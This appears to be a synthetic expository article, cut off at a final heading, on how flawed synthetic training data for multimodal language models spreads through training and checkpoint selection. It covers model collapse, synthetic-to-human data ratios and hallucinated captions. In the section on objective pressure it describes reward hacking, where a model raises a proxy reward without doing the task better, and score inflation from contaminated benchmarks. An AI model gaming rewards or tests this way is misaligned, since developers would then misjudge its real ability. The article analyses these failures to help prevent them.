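# Risk propagation across the model update in synthetic data pipelines for multimodal language models

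## What crosses the update boundary, and the four things it can change

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that also takes images, video, documents or screens as input and answers in text or actions. Training one requires many examples that link words to pictures, which are slow and expensive for people to write. Developers therefore rely on synthetic data, meaning training examples, labels, preferences or scores that a model or program has produced, rewritten or selected. NVIDIA fine-tuned the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) on about 434 million samples, counting repeats. For the image portion, it used other models to relabel noisy data and to write questions, answers and reasoning.

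Some synthetic data is wrong, and some of the wrong data passes the checks. Risk propagation occurs when such flawed data enters training or influences the choice of which model to keep. *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey from June 2026, places the decisive moment at the "update boundary", its own term for the point at which accepted data or scores change a model's parameters or decide which model the developer keeps. The survey is a synthesis with no experiments of its own, so it provides a framework and notation, but the evidence has to come from other sources.

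### From a picture to a change in the parameters

A second network, the vision encoder, turns an image into vectors before it reaches the language model. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels gives 1,024 patches. The model then merges every four patches into one, and a small network called a projector maps the result into the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives 256 image vectors in line with the text. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (Youtu Foundation Model Team, 2026) describes a system in which the image vectors replace placeholders in the text and a mask marks the positions that count towards the training loss.

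Training then proceeds in stages, and each stage uses a record differently. Suppose a record contains a bar chart of quarterly sales, the question "Which quarter had the highest sales?", and the stored answer "Q3", but the chart shows the highest sales in Q2.

Pretraining, by far the largest stage, teaches the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous general corpus. The chart record is one more sequence among billions, and it nudges the model's sense of what text goes with what picture. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses a smaller, curated set and treats the record as a demonstration to imitate. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), on a document-reading model, writes out the loss for an image, an instruction and a target text y. Dropping the average over records, it is

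```
loss = − Σ_t log p(y_t | image, instruction, y_1 … y_(t−1))
```

Here y_t is the t-th token, or word piece, of the target. Lowering the loss makes "Q3" more probable for this chart. The image enters the formula only as a condition, so a model that can predict the answer from the question alone gets just as low a loss as one that measures the bars. Predicting the answer without using the image is a visual shortcut. A model that does this loses its grounding, which is the dependence of its answers on what the image shows.

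Preference optimisation raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. NVIDIA sampled candidate answers from its model and labelled them by whether the outcome was correct. Under that procedure, the faulty chart record does extra harm because the true answer, "Q2", becomes a negative example. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), preference training improves visual faithfulness only to the extent that the feedback separates grounded content from fluent but unsupported answers.

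In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own outputs instead of copying a target text, and training maximises the expected reward over them (*Controllable AI*, 2026). The reward may come from a rule, such as a match with the stored answer, or from a reward model, which is trained on comparisons to score answers. Either way, it is a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality the developer wants. A wrong reward rule applies to every answer the model writes, whereas a wrong label in SFT teaches one wrong answer. NVIDIA's RL stage had the model write 16 answers per prompt.

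### The pipeline in symbols

The survey describes a human-origin record, one that people or the world supplied and the pipeline did not generate, by four parts: a text instruction, the non-textual source (the image, say), the target answer, and optional metadata such as licence or origin. D_H stands for the set of such records. The rest of the pipeline takes four lines:

```
C        = G(S_0, E, P)
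D_S      = V(C)
D_train  = I(D_H, D_S)
θ⁺       = Update(θ, D_train)
```

S_0 is the set of seeds. The generator G, often called the teacher, expands the seeds into candidates C using outside tools E and prompts P. The verifier V is a rule, tool or model that accepts or rejects candidates, and in the survey's broad usage may also rank or repair them. D_S is the accepted synthetic data. Integration, I, covers how the developer formats the two sets, in what proportion and order they enter training, and which training objective each record serves. The update changes the parameters of the model being trained, called the student, from θ to θ⁺.

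Suppose a developer wants a model that reads charts and uses real charts as seeds. One model rewrites each seed as plotting code, a second varies the code, and a program renders the results until there are one million chart images. A model then writes a question and an answer for each image. A verifier discards any image with visible faults and any answer it judges wrong. The developer mixes what remains with human-origin charts, runs SFT and then RL, saves checkpoints (copies of the parameters at one moment of training), and keeps the one that scores best on a chart benchmark.

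This is close to real practice. *ChartNet* (Kondic, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned 150,000 seed charts into 1.5 million synthetic samples. On average, 77% of the plotting scripts ran, and the filter model flagged a visual error in 36.5% of the rendered images. Human annotators also checked 3,157 randomly chosen charts and found faults that affected readability in 14.9% of charts before filtering and 5.9% after.

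At those rates, the developer needs about 1.3 million scripts to get one million images. The filter removes 365,000 of the images and passes 635,000, of which about 37,000 are still hard to read. The same figures imply that the filter caught about 112,000 of the 149,000 charts that human annotators would have faulted, and removed roughly 250,000 that they would have passed. The filter removed some of those 250,000 because it looked for any visual error, while the annotators' figure counts only faults that hurt readability. A readability check covers only the images, so these figures don't measure how many of the stored answers are wrong.

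### Two gates

An error in the chart pipeline can take effect at two places. The training gate is where D_train enters the update. The selection gate is where the developer compares checkpoints and keeps one. The survey's text covers both, but its update equation describes only training. Selection needs a line of its own:

```
θ_kept = the checkpoint θ_k with the highest score S(θ_k)
```

At this gate, S changes no parameters but decides which ones the user gets. It can introduce errors even when every record is clean. Benchmark scores are noisy, so the highest of many scores is, on average, above the true quality of the checkpoint that earned it. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often this leads to accepting an update that doesn't help. The study applied the usual rule of accepting any update that raises the validation score, then scored each accepted update on data held out from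 the start. Across five collections of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of accepted updates were no better than the model they replaced. The share was 38% to 64% when the apparent gain was half a point or less, and at most 4% when it was above two points. The study used small conventional classifiers, many of them clinical, so the percentages do not carry over to MLLMs, but the mechanism does because it requires only noisy scores and a choice among candidates.

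The same score can also be used on both sides of the update boundary, as the training reward and as the evaluation metric. *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models* (2026) uses its benchmark's answer parser and metrics as the RL reward, after first auditing the metrics for shortcuts. This is the right order, because training on an unaudited metric would teach the model to exploit any fault in the parser, and the higher benchmark scores would then be mistaken for skill.

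An error is usually easy to remove before either gate. In *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), developers building a synthetic dataset first generate a small preview, inspect a few records and change the specification, and only then generate at full scale. Rejected records are labelled with the checks they failed. The Youtu team likewise logged a reason for every item it removed from its image-and-text web data, so changing a filter threshold means recomputing over stored scores, without rerunning the scoring models. Even when a dataset has to be regenerated from scratch, the time and hardware needed are known, since Kondic and colleagues produced about a million annotated data points a week on more than a hundred GPUs.

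After training, deleting a record from the dataset does not remove its influence, which is spread through the parameters along with that of all the other data, and later steps have built on it. Even finding a suspect record takes considerable work. *Youtu-VL 2.0* describes a monitor that logs which dataset rows were in the batch when the loss jumps, so that engineers can reconstruct them offline. The findings inform data fixes for later versions of the model, but the team acknowledges that these logs do not establish the cause of a spike. A chart with a plausible wrong answer may not cause a spike. If the student then becomes the teacher for the next dataset, it passes the fault on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that without real data as an anchor and careful auditing, the risks compound with every iteration.

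A bad decision at the selection gate is easier to reverse, provided the developer kept the other checkpoints and notices the mistake before anyone builds on the wrong one.

### The four effects

The **training distribution**, the mix of examples the student sees, can shift. If the chart verifier penalizes overlapping text, it will reject dense charts with many labels more often than plain ones. Even if each rejection is defensible, the student ends up with few dense charts to learn from. If this loss of rare content repeats over generations of models trained on model output, it can end in model collapse.

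**Changed objective pressure** means that the loss or reward favors something other than the intended task. In the chart pipeline, a reward that checks answers against a faulty key rewards misreading the chart. Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to raise the proxy reward without doing the task better. The usual filters may not remove prompts with wrong stored answers. Before image RL, NVIDIA had the starting model attempt each prompt eight times and kept only those it solved less than 80% of the time, to avoid wasting effort on easy ones. A prompt with a wrong stored answer looks hard and is kept, because a model that reads the chart correctly scores zero. NVIDIA's later mixed-media stage also set a minimum pass rate of 10%, which would remove a prompt if the model never gave the stored answer.

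**Changed behaviour.** The student acts differently on new inputs. If every generated chart prints its values above the bars, the student learns to read the printed numbers and guesses when a newspaper chart leaves them out. A student can also learn bad reasoning from records with correct answers. For simple questions, the Youtu team accepts a generated chain of reasoning when its final answer agrees with the reference, and states explicitly that this does not verify the intermediate steps.

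**Misreported capability.** The published score may not match the model's real ability. The most obvious cause is contamination, the presence of test images, questions or answers, or near copies, in the training data. The model can then get credit for reading a benchmark chart when it has only recalled the answer. A test set from the same source as the training data can also mislead, in a less obvious way. Kondic and colleagues drew 2,000 test charts at random from ChartNet, their synthetic corpus. Training on ChartNet raised a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model's score for summarizing these charts from 51.2 to 80.3. On ChartCap, a public benchmark of real-world charts, the model's score on one measure of overlap with the reference summaries (ROUGE-L) rose only from 20.9 to 22.1. The metrics differ, so the gains are not comparable point for point, and a 2-billion-parameter Granite model improved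 far more on the public test, from 9.6 to 24.9. The team published both sets of results, but reporting only the in-house set would have given too favorable an impression of the LLaVA model.

The survey links several accepted signals to their effects in general terms. For example, imperfect verifiers and reward models reshape the accepted data, and contamination undermines both training and evaluation. The table below works out these links for each signal in the chart pipeline. Its cells describe mechanisms and don't give measured effect sizes.

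| Accepted signal | Training distribution | Objective pressure | Behaviour | Reported capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed sample: a chart with a wrong stored answer | Adds a mismatched picture and text | Makes the wrong answer the target | Student misreads similar charts | A test set with the same fault marks the misreading as correct |
| Verifier score that favours plain charts | Thins out dense charts | Little in SFT; direct if the same score later serves as the reward | Student does worse on cluttered charts | Test charts that passed the same verifier hide the weakness |
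| Reward that pays for matching a faulty key | Leaves stored data alone, but changes the answers the model writes and learns from | Pays for the wrong thing on every attempt | Student favours whatever answers score well | Inflates the score if the benchmark shares the key or metric |
| Leaked test item | Adds test content to the mix | Pays for recall | Student recalls the answer without reading the chart | Raises the score with no matching gain in skill |

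The last row differs from the rest because a leaked item can be flawless. If its chart is legible and its answer is right, a quality filter would likely pass it. A leaked item can also do damage without entering training, if the developer uses it to choose among checkpoints and then reports the winning checkpoint's score.

The size of the effect depends on the flaw. *R1-SyntheticVL* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of one 7-billion-parameter model on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning over images. The original model scored 68.2. Training on synthetic problems lowered the score to 66.3 when the pictures came from Stable Diffusion, an older image generator, and raised it to 70.8 when they came from the much stronger Nano Banana Pro. The full method reached 75.6, but it added several generating models, a panel of judges and a push towards harder problems all at once,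 so the last gain cannot be attributed to the judging alone.

By contrast, *Effective Training Data Synthesis for Improving MLLM Chart Understanding* (2025) reports that training on its chart dataset improved the baseline by 11.58% without filtering the questions and answers, and by only slightly more, 11.96%, with filtering. Some accepted errors evidently do little harm. A likely reason is that scattered mistakes partly cancel when the loss is averaged over many records, whereas mistakes in the same direction, such as illegible pictures from a weak generator or the consistent preference of one verifier, add up.

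## Setting the share of synthetic data without losing rare content

If a generator rarely produces some kind of document, that kind will be scarce in every dataset it generates. A student model trained on this data may barely be able to read such documents, even if every record is correct and passes every check. The problem is the proportions, which the developer sets at the integration step when deciding how much synthetic data to use and whether to add it to the human-origin data or replace that data.

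### How a rare concept disappears

Suppose a concept occurs in a fraction p of all records, and a dataset holds n records drawn at random. One draw misses the concept with probability 1 − p, so all n draws miss it with probability

```
P(absent) = (1 − p)^n ≈ exp(−np)
```

If a type of content makes up 1 in 10,000 records, a random sample of 10,000 records will contain one example on average, but has a 37% chance of containing none. Tripling the sample to 30,000 records cuts that chance to 5%. As a rule of thumb, a random sample needs about 3/p records to have a 95% chance of containing at least one example, where p is the content's share of all records.

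Suppose a model reproduces the frequencies in that dataset exactly and generates 10,000 new records, and the next model trains on those alone. If the dataset had no example of the concept, the model gives it probability zero and it cannot return. If the dataset had one example, the next dataset has the same 37% chance of missing it. Counting the first dataset as round one, the chance that the concept has vanished is 53% by round two, 73% by round five and 84% by round ten. For a concept ten times as common, the chance is 4% by round five and 18% by round ten.

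Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that this process, with full replacement and a fixed sample size, eventually gives all the probability to a single outcome. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share.

Real generators differ from this simple model in two ways. First, a neural network usually gives every output some small probability, so nothing is strictly impossible, but a layout with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly be missing from a million samples. Second, generators lose rare content faster than chance alone would explain. Common decoding methods favour high-probability text, so even a perfect model would over-represent common cases (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025, *FORTIFAI*).

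### Adding and replacing

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 human-origin document pages, of which 1,000 (0.1%) have a rare layout. The generator produces that layout in 0.02% of its pages. The developer wants three-quarters of the mix to be synthetic, and can either add 3,000,000 synthetic pages or replace 750,000 of the human-origin pages with synthetic ones.

| | Add 3,000,000 | Replace 75% |
|---|---|---|
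| Total pages | 4,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rare layout, human-origin | 1,000 | 250 |
| Rare layout, synthetic | 600 | 150 |
| Rare layout, total | 1,600 | 400 |
| Share of the mix | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The share is the same because it depends only on the synthetic fraction λ and the two rates. It equals (1 − λ) × 0.1% + λ × 0.02%, which is 0.04% when λ is 0.75.

The count limits how many variants of the layout the student can learn from. A set of 1,600 pages, 1,000 of them from real documents, gives it more variants than a set of 400. The share determines how heavily the layout weighs in the training loss, which is an average over records. With batches of 1,000 pages, the layout appeared about once per batch in the original data, and it appears twice in every five batches in either mix. The share also affects how often the student will produce the layout if it later serves as a generator.

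If the developer can train on only 1,000,000 pages, the student gets about 400 pages with the rare layout from either mix. Adding then makes those pages more varied but not more numerous. Sampling each human page with the layout about 3.4 times as often would bring the layout's share of the enlarged mix back to 0.1%, but it wouldn't supply any new variants, and heavy repetition encourages memorization.

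Over several rounds, adding synthetic data and replacing real data with it give increasingly different results. The next table gives expected counts, assuming that each new generator trains on the latest mix and under-produces the layout by the same factor of five.

| Policy in every round | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all 1,000,000 pages | 200 (0.02%) | 8 (0.0008%) | practically none |
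| Replace all but 250,000 human pages | 400 (0.04%) | 297 (0.030%) | 294 (0.029%) |
| Keep everything and add 3,000,000 pages | 1,600 (0.04%) | 1,998 (0.020%) | 2,548 (0.008%) |

Adding synthetic pages to the existing data never discards a human-made page, so the number of examples of the layout can only rise. Their share of the data keeps falling, however, because each round adds three million pages from a generator whose training data contained the layout less often than the previous generator's. Fixing the human-made share of the data at a quarter stops the fall at 0.029%, but leaves only about 300 examples. A developer can preserve the higher count and stop the fall in share by storing every page and fixing the proportion of human-made pages in each training batch.

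### Why researchers disagree about collapse

Much of the published dispute comes from different assumptions about what happens to the old data, and from different meanings of "collapse".

Shumailov and colleagues assumed the harshest case, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output. In their experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small text model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from those articles, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. Performance fell, but less severely than their theorem suggests, and the later models still learned part of the task. When they kept a random 10% of the original data, the degradation was minor, although that run also used twice as many epochs (passes over the data).

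Keeping human data does not always prevent harm. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analysed a single round of linear regression on a mixture. In their setting the synthetic labels follow a rule that differs from the true one by a fixed amount, c². With n records, d input dimensions, label noise σ² and a synthetic share p₂, the test error is approximately

```
error ≈ σ² d/n + p₂² c²
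```

More data shrinks only the first term, so the second sets a floor on the error. If σ² and c² both equal 1, a 10% synthetic share sets the floor at 0.01, which equals the sampling error at 100 records per dimension. At a 1% share, the floor is 0.0001 and matters only at around 10,000 records per dimension. Within the model, the team is therefore right to warn that 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, but collapse there means that extra data eventually stops helping, and the damage can be very small. Giving the synthetic records less weight lowers the floor without removing it. In experiments with GPT-2 models on children's stories, even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the gains from more data.

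In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two methods: replacing the earlier data with each round's output, and accumulating data by adding that output to everything before it. They trained text models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short stories. Test loss rose from round to round under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation. Dataset size did not explain the difference, because models trained on fully synthetic datasets grown to the same size still got worse, only more slowly. For linear regression, Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had already shown that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds under replacement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended that analysis and proved that the error stays bounded under accumulation, because round i adds an error proportional to 1/i² and the sum of 1/i² never exceeds π²/6. After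 ten rounds, the error is about ten times its first value under replacement and at most 1.55 times under accumulation.

This bound is compatible with the error floor in *Strong Model Collapse* because the two results make different assumptions about label error. In the accumulating loop, the synthetic labels come from a model fitted to the data, so their error shrinks as each round gets more data. *Strong Model Collapse* assumes the error stays fixed however much data there is. A teacher that misreads stacked bar charts the same way every time is closer to that assumption, and accumulation would preserve its mistakes.

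*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) extended the favourable result to maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable and is the principle behind the SFT loss. If each round adds n samples, the error stays within a constant multiple of √(log(d/δ)/n) with probability 1 − δ, where d is now the number of parameters. For large enough n, this bound does not depend on the number of rounds, even as the human share approaches zero. The proof requires smooth distributions, a model family that contains the true distribution, and synthetic samples drawn faithfully from the model. A production pipeline breaks the last condition whenever it decodes conservatively or filters the output. Barzilai and Shamir also constructed model families that learn well from real data but can fail by the second round of accumulation, even with all the original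 data still in the training set.

Even a guarantee about average error may not protect rare content. If the rare layout makes up 0.1% of pages and the student's loss on it doubles, the average loss over all pages rises by only about 0.1%, which nobody would notice. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model of human faces. When they accumulated data, the model kept major variation such as gender but stopped producing minor details such as glasses, and its test error still rose slowly.

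Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of it, some of which conflict. For example, one group reported an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the same plot did not show collapse because the rise had stopped. *Position*, whose lead author also worked on the accumulation study, argues that catastrophic failure is unlikely because developers keep old data and improve their filters. It also forecasts that some real tail data will be lost, but leaves open how much and how fast. Its argument concerns pretraining on the web, where nobody deletes the old data. A team that rebuilds a fine-tuning set with its latest model can easily replace old data by accident.

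Rare concepts can disappear long before total collapse. In the simple resampling model, Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the expected time to total collapse is roughly the dataset size times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the starting distribution, which means trillions of successive models for web-scale data. But a concept with an expected count of one can vanish in the first round.

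Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested a setup between the two extremes on newer text models, including a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters. At each stage they regenerated the whole previous dataset with the latest model and added one batch of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15% over six stages. They could not reliably observe collapse with fewer than six stages. To counter collapse, they ignored the loss on any token that the model already predicted with high confidence, and they report that models trained this way tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data.

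The type of synthetic data also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that, in one round of text pretraining, mixing rephrased web text with natural text did not harm performance, while newly generated textbook-style text often did, even alongside a large proportion of natural text. Rephrased text keeps the subject of the human document it is based on, whereas the subject of textbook-style text depends largely on the model and its prompts. This may be why the textbook-style text did worse.

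### Ten generations of captions and pictures

Most of this work uses one model and one kind of data. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, tested both a captioning model, BLIP-2, and an image generator, Stable Diffusion, which they give as version 1.5 in the main text and 1.4 in the tables. Both started from 1,000 captioned photographs in the COCO dataset. In each of ten generations, the captioning model described the same photographs and then trained on its own captions, while the image model generated pictures from the same captions and then trained on those pictures. For comparison, the team also trained each model repeatedly on the human-captioned photographs, and on the output of the original model.

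The variety of the pictures, measured as variance in the representation of CLIP (a model that maps images and text into one space), fell four times as fast as under training on real photographs. Backgrounds and objects that the captions did not mention disappeared. As a result, the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, rose throughout, so a developer watching only that score would have concluded that the generator was improving.

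The captions, by contrast, became more varied and less grammatical. By generation ten, the model used about 200 more distinct tokens on the test images than the one trained on human captions, and its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, had risen sharply. The captions' CLIP score rose until generation three and then fell, while CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, peaked at generation five. Other measures of overlap with human captions dropped more sharply. Hu and colleagues suggest that the variety of the images made the text more varied. A check for shrinking vocabulary would not have detected this decline in quality.

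The pictures also became more saturated in colour. The team asked for 100 pictures of people in each of ten occupations, without mentioning gender. By generation ten, the share of women had risen, even in occupations where the original model already drew mostly women. When the team lowered the saturation after every generation, the gender balance moved back towards the original for most occupations. The colour drift therefore probably caused the gender shift, and checking captions for gendered words would not have revealed this.

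Hu and colleagues then tried several changes to the loop. In frozen relabelling, a second model with fixed parameters writes a new caption for each synthetic picture, or draws a new picture for each synthetic caption, so the pair matches again. In joint training, both models learn from the pairs they produce together. The table shows the quality at generation ten. FID is the statistical distance between generated and real images, and BLEU-4 measures the overlap in word sequences between generated and human captions.

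| Setup | FID (lower is better) | BLEU-4 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Model trains on its own latest output | 253.2 ± 5.4 | 0.017 ± 0.012 |
| Model trains only on the original model's output | 242.1 ± 5.8 | 0.039 ± 0.001 |
| Frozen relabelling | 223.1 ± 8.2 | 0.032 ± 0.018 |
| Best frozen extra generator | 194.2 | 0.071 |
| Joint training | 312.5 | 0.009 |

Frozen relabelling clearly helped the pictures, but its error bar for captions overlaps that of the plain loop, so the benefit there is uncertain. Joint training scored worst in both columns, but the team gives no error bars for it, and the caption difference is well within the noise. Adding data from a different frozen generator (Flux.1 for pictures, MiniCPM for captions) gave the best results, possibly because both are newer and stronger models. In the second row, ten generations of training on the original model's pictures scored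 only 11 points better than the full loop, so most of the damage may come from training heavily on one model's output, with recursion adding a little more.

These numbers are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a current pipeline. At the stated batch sizes, each generation made 16 passes over the 1,000 pictures and 32 over the 1,000 captions, which raises the risk of overfitting. BLIP-2 also dates from 2023. Its captions before fine-tuning were much longer than COCO's, so some of the early drop in the caption scores reflects a difference in style. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer models. The finding most likely to apply to current pipelines is that variety and alignment scores can move in either direction while quality falls.

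*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026), the closest recent work, supports that caution. Zhang, Du and Luhan retrained an image generator for six rounds on small pools of clothing pictures, mixing fresh real examples with slightly perturbed output from the previous round. Afterwards, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, the rare class, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. The perturbation had pushed other items over the classifier's boundary, so they were counted as bags, and had scattered the actual bags away from their centre. Counting dense charts with an automatic tagger could be misleading in the same way.

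### Concept counts and current mixtures

How much a student loses when a concept becomes rarer depends on how performance varies with frequency. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five image-text datasets and tested 34 models trained on them. Performance on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount each time the concept became ten times as frequent. The pattern persisted after the team removed the 50 million training samples most similar to the test sets.

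On that scale, going from 1,000 examples of the rare layout to 1,600 is a fifth of a tenfold step up, and going from 1,000 to 400 is two-fifths of a tenfold step down. This is only a rough guide, because the study compared different concepts instead of varying the frequency of any one. It also tested CLIP models and image generators, not MLLMs, and a model may learn less from a synthetic page than from a real one.

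The same study found that many training images show a concept that their captions omit, or have captions that name a concept they don't show. Synthetic captions for real images can repair the omissions by naming rare content that is already in the picture. In *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2025), synthetic captions raised the number of concepts named per caption from about 0.08 to 2.3, a factor of 29. The number of different concepts in a batch of 16,384 rose only from about 300 to 430, so most of the new mentions were of concepts that the batch already covered.

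Current practice relies on this kind of relabelling. *OpenVision 2* (2025) reports that replacing the alt-text (the short descriptions on web pages) with model-written captions added 5.1 points on TextVQA and 53 on OCR-Bench, two tests of reading text in images. The project chose a captioner that takes both the image and the original alt-text as input, partly because this added diversity. Alt-text often contains names that a captioner cannot get from the pixels, so discarding it can remove rare content. Captions can also be false, so they need separate screening. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), the developers regenerated their captions once with a fixed model and used the result for every training recipe, so no caption came from a model that had trained on earlier captions. This frozen relabelling of real images is much safer than the loop that Hu and colleagues studied.

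None of these works supports a universal ratio of synthetic to human-origin data. *Unbundling* uses a 70:30 mixture, but that is the ratio of text to image-text sequences, chosen by comparing several mixtures on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A ratio that works for one model may work poorly for another, because the right value depends on how far the generator's output differs from real data and on which rare content the product needs.

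### Choosing a mix and watching it

For most teams, the easiest protection is to keep every human-origin record permanently and tag each synthetic record with its generator and round. Teams have to tag records from the start. Data collected as human-origin from recent web pages may already contain model output, and *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collapse give no procedure for telling whether an unlabelled corpus is affected.

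The developer can then list the rare content that matters, such as sideways tables or handwritten forms, and calculate the count and share of each in the proposed mix. If the count is too low, the developer can collect more real examples or deliberately generate that content from real seeds. If only the share is too low, sampling those records more often is enough. When real images have poor captions, relabelling them with a frozen model is safer than generating new images. In later rounds, returning to the original generator, or adding an unrelated one, avoids training each model on its predecessor's output. Filtering can help or do harm, depending on which records the verifier rejects.

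To choose the share, a team can train small models at several synthetic fractions, such as 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%, keeping the total number of training records the same so that the effect of extra training isn't mistaken for a benefit of the mixture. The comparison should include a human-origin test set for each important rare category. At 80% accuracy, a test set of 400 pages from one category gives a standard error of two points. If a general benchmark contains only ten such pages, the standard error for that category is about 13 points, which would hide all but a very large loss.

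Several warning signs are cheap to monitor between rounds:

- Accuracy on a rare category falls while the overall average holds steady. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list this among the early signals.
- The entropy of the output or its number of distinct phrases moves sharply. The review warns of a fall, but the BLIP-2 captions show that a rise can be just as bad.
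- Image-text alignment improves while the variety of the images shrinks.
- An automatic tagger finds as many rare items as before, but a person looking at 50 of them finds few typical ones.
- Saturation, caption length or another simple property drifts in the same direction every round.

When one of these appears, the developer can compare the new output with the original generator's output on the same prompts to see whether the drift came from retraining or was there from the start. If it came from retraining, the developer can go back to the last unaffected generator and rebuild the mix from the stored human-origin data.

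## Screening samples for false content and hidden teacher preferences

A model that captions a picture of a kitchen may mention a refrigerator that isn't there, because most kitchens have one. Developers call this a hallucination. The harm to the student depends on how often the error occurs, and even more on whether it recurs in the same kind of picture.

### How a wrong sample changes the student

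Suppose a share q of the captions for one kind of image mention a refrigerator, and the student gives that mention a probability p. The average training loss on this choice is

```
loss(p) = − q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)
```

which is lowest at p = q. A student that fits its data perfectly therefore learns how often captions of such images mention a refrigerator, whether or not one is there.

If 5% of the captions for kitchens without a refrigerator mention one anyway, a student that samples words in proportion to their probability will make the same mistake about 5% of the time. A student that always picks the most likely word (greedy decoding) will never make it. If 60% of the captions are wrong, the sampling student errs 60% of the time and the greedy student errs every time. Many deployed models fall in between because they sample at a low temperature, which favours likely words. At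 a temperature of 0.5, a 5% error rate falls to 0.3%, while a 60% error rate rises to 69%.

The student learns a separate error rate for every context it can tell apart. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of kitchens without refrigerators, and 50 of their captions falsely mention one. If the 50 are scattered at random, the greedy student makes no mistakes. If all 50 fall among the 80 kitchens with a microwave in view, the error rate there is 62.5%, and the greedy student mentions a refrigerator in every such kitchen. An audit of only the overall rate would report 5% in both cases.

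Errors also have to be consistent to change the student's most likely answer. If 60% of captions get a car's colour wrong but are split evenly among six wrong colours, each wrong colour appears in 10% of captions, and the true colour, at 40%, is still the most likely. Scattered errors mostly make the student less certain, but a systematic error, which repeats the same falsehood in the same setting, can become its standard answer.

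Other training objectives lessen this problem but don't eliminate it. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026) describes a student that learns to match a single averaged vector for each caption instead of its individual words. Averaging reduces the effect of a badly chosen word, but the report acknowledges that systematic hallucinations and omissions can still reach the student. It did not measure how much gets through.

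### How often generated captions are wrong

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, had Gemini 3 Pro write long captions for 1,000 images and paid annotators to correct every factual error. The table gives their results, with error counts converted to rates per 1,000 words.

| Images | Average words per caption | Captions with an error | Errors per 1,000 words | Most common errors |
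|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature photographs | 148 | 26% | 2.3 | Colour, type of object |
| Charts | 197 | 41% | 4.9 | Misread text |
| Software screens | 196 | 68% | 7.0 | Misread text |
| Film posters | 257 | 90% | 11.2 | Spatial relations |
| Film frames | 214 | 88% | 14.3 | Spatial relations |

These rates probably overstate the problem for an ordinary collection, because the team chose images that tend to cause hallucinations, and Google has since released newer models. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found very few hallucinations in scene descriptions by recent multimodal models, but it counted only invented objects, while Wang and colleagues also counted wrong positions, colours and words.

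*Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tracked its captioner by the share of captions with no false detail. This common measure gives longer captions worse scores even when the error rate per word is the same. At two errors per 1,000 words, about 10% of 50-word captions would contain an error, compared with 39% of 250-word captions.

None of these rates shows whether the errors are systematic. *Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tests for this. It splits captions into sentences, groups sentences with similar meanings, and has a vision-language model check each group against the images. It then takes the group that matches worst and looks for a visual feature that those images share. In a sample of 10,000 records from ShareGPT4V, a public training set with model-written captions, the tool found that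 false mentions of a white tablecloth were 17.2 times as likely when the image contained a table. In captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, false mentions of handbags were 3.1 times as likely when the image contained a bus.

Ratios like these show where an error occurs, but not how common it is. If false tablecloths appeared in 0.1% of captions without a table, a ratio of 17.2 would put them in 1.7% of captions with one, far too few to mislead a greedy student. The tool also misses many errors. The team planted a known systematic error in each of 420 test datasets, and the tool identified both the false statement and its visual cue in at most 63.8% of them, even with five guesses at each. The best model given a sample of the data directly in its prompt reached 17.1%.

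Captions can also do harm without being false. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports that synthetic video captions improved retrieval but lowered classification accuracy. The developers suspected repetitive phrasing, which they found at a rate of about 3%, and used a small language model to rewrite the captions. A rewriter given only the text can remove repetition but cannot check whether the caption fits the video.

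### What happens when researchers add false answers

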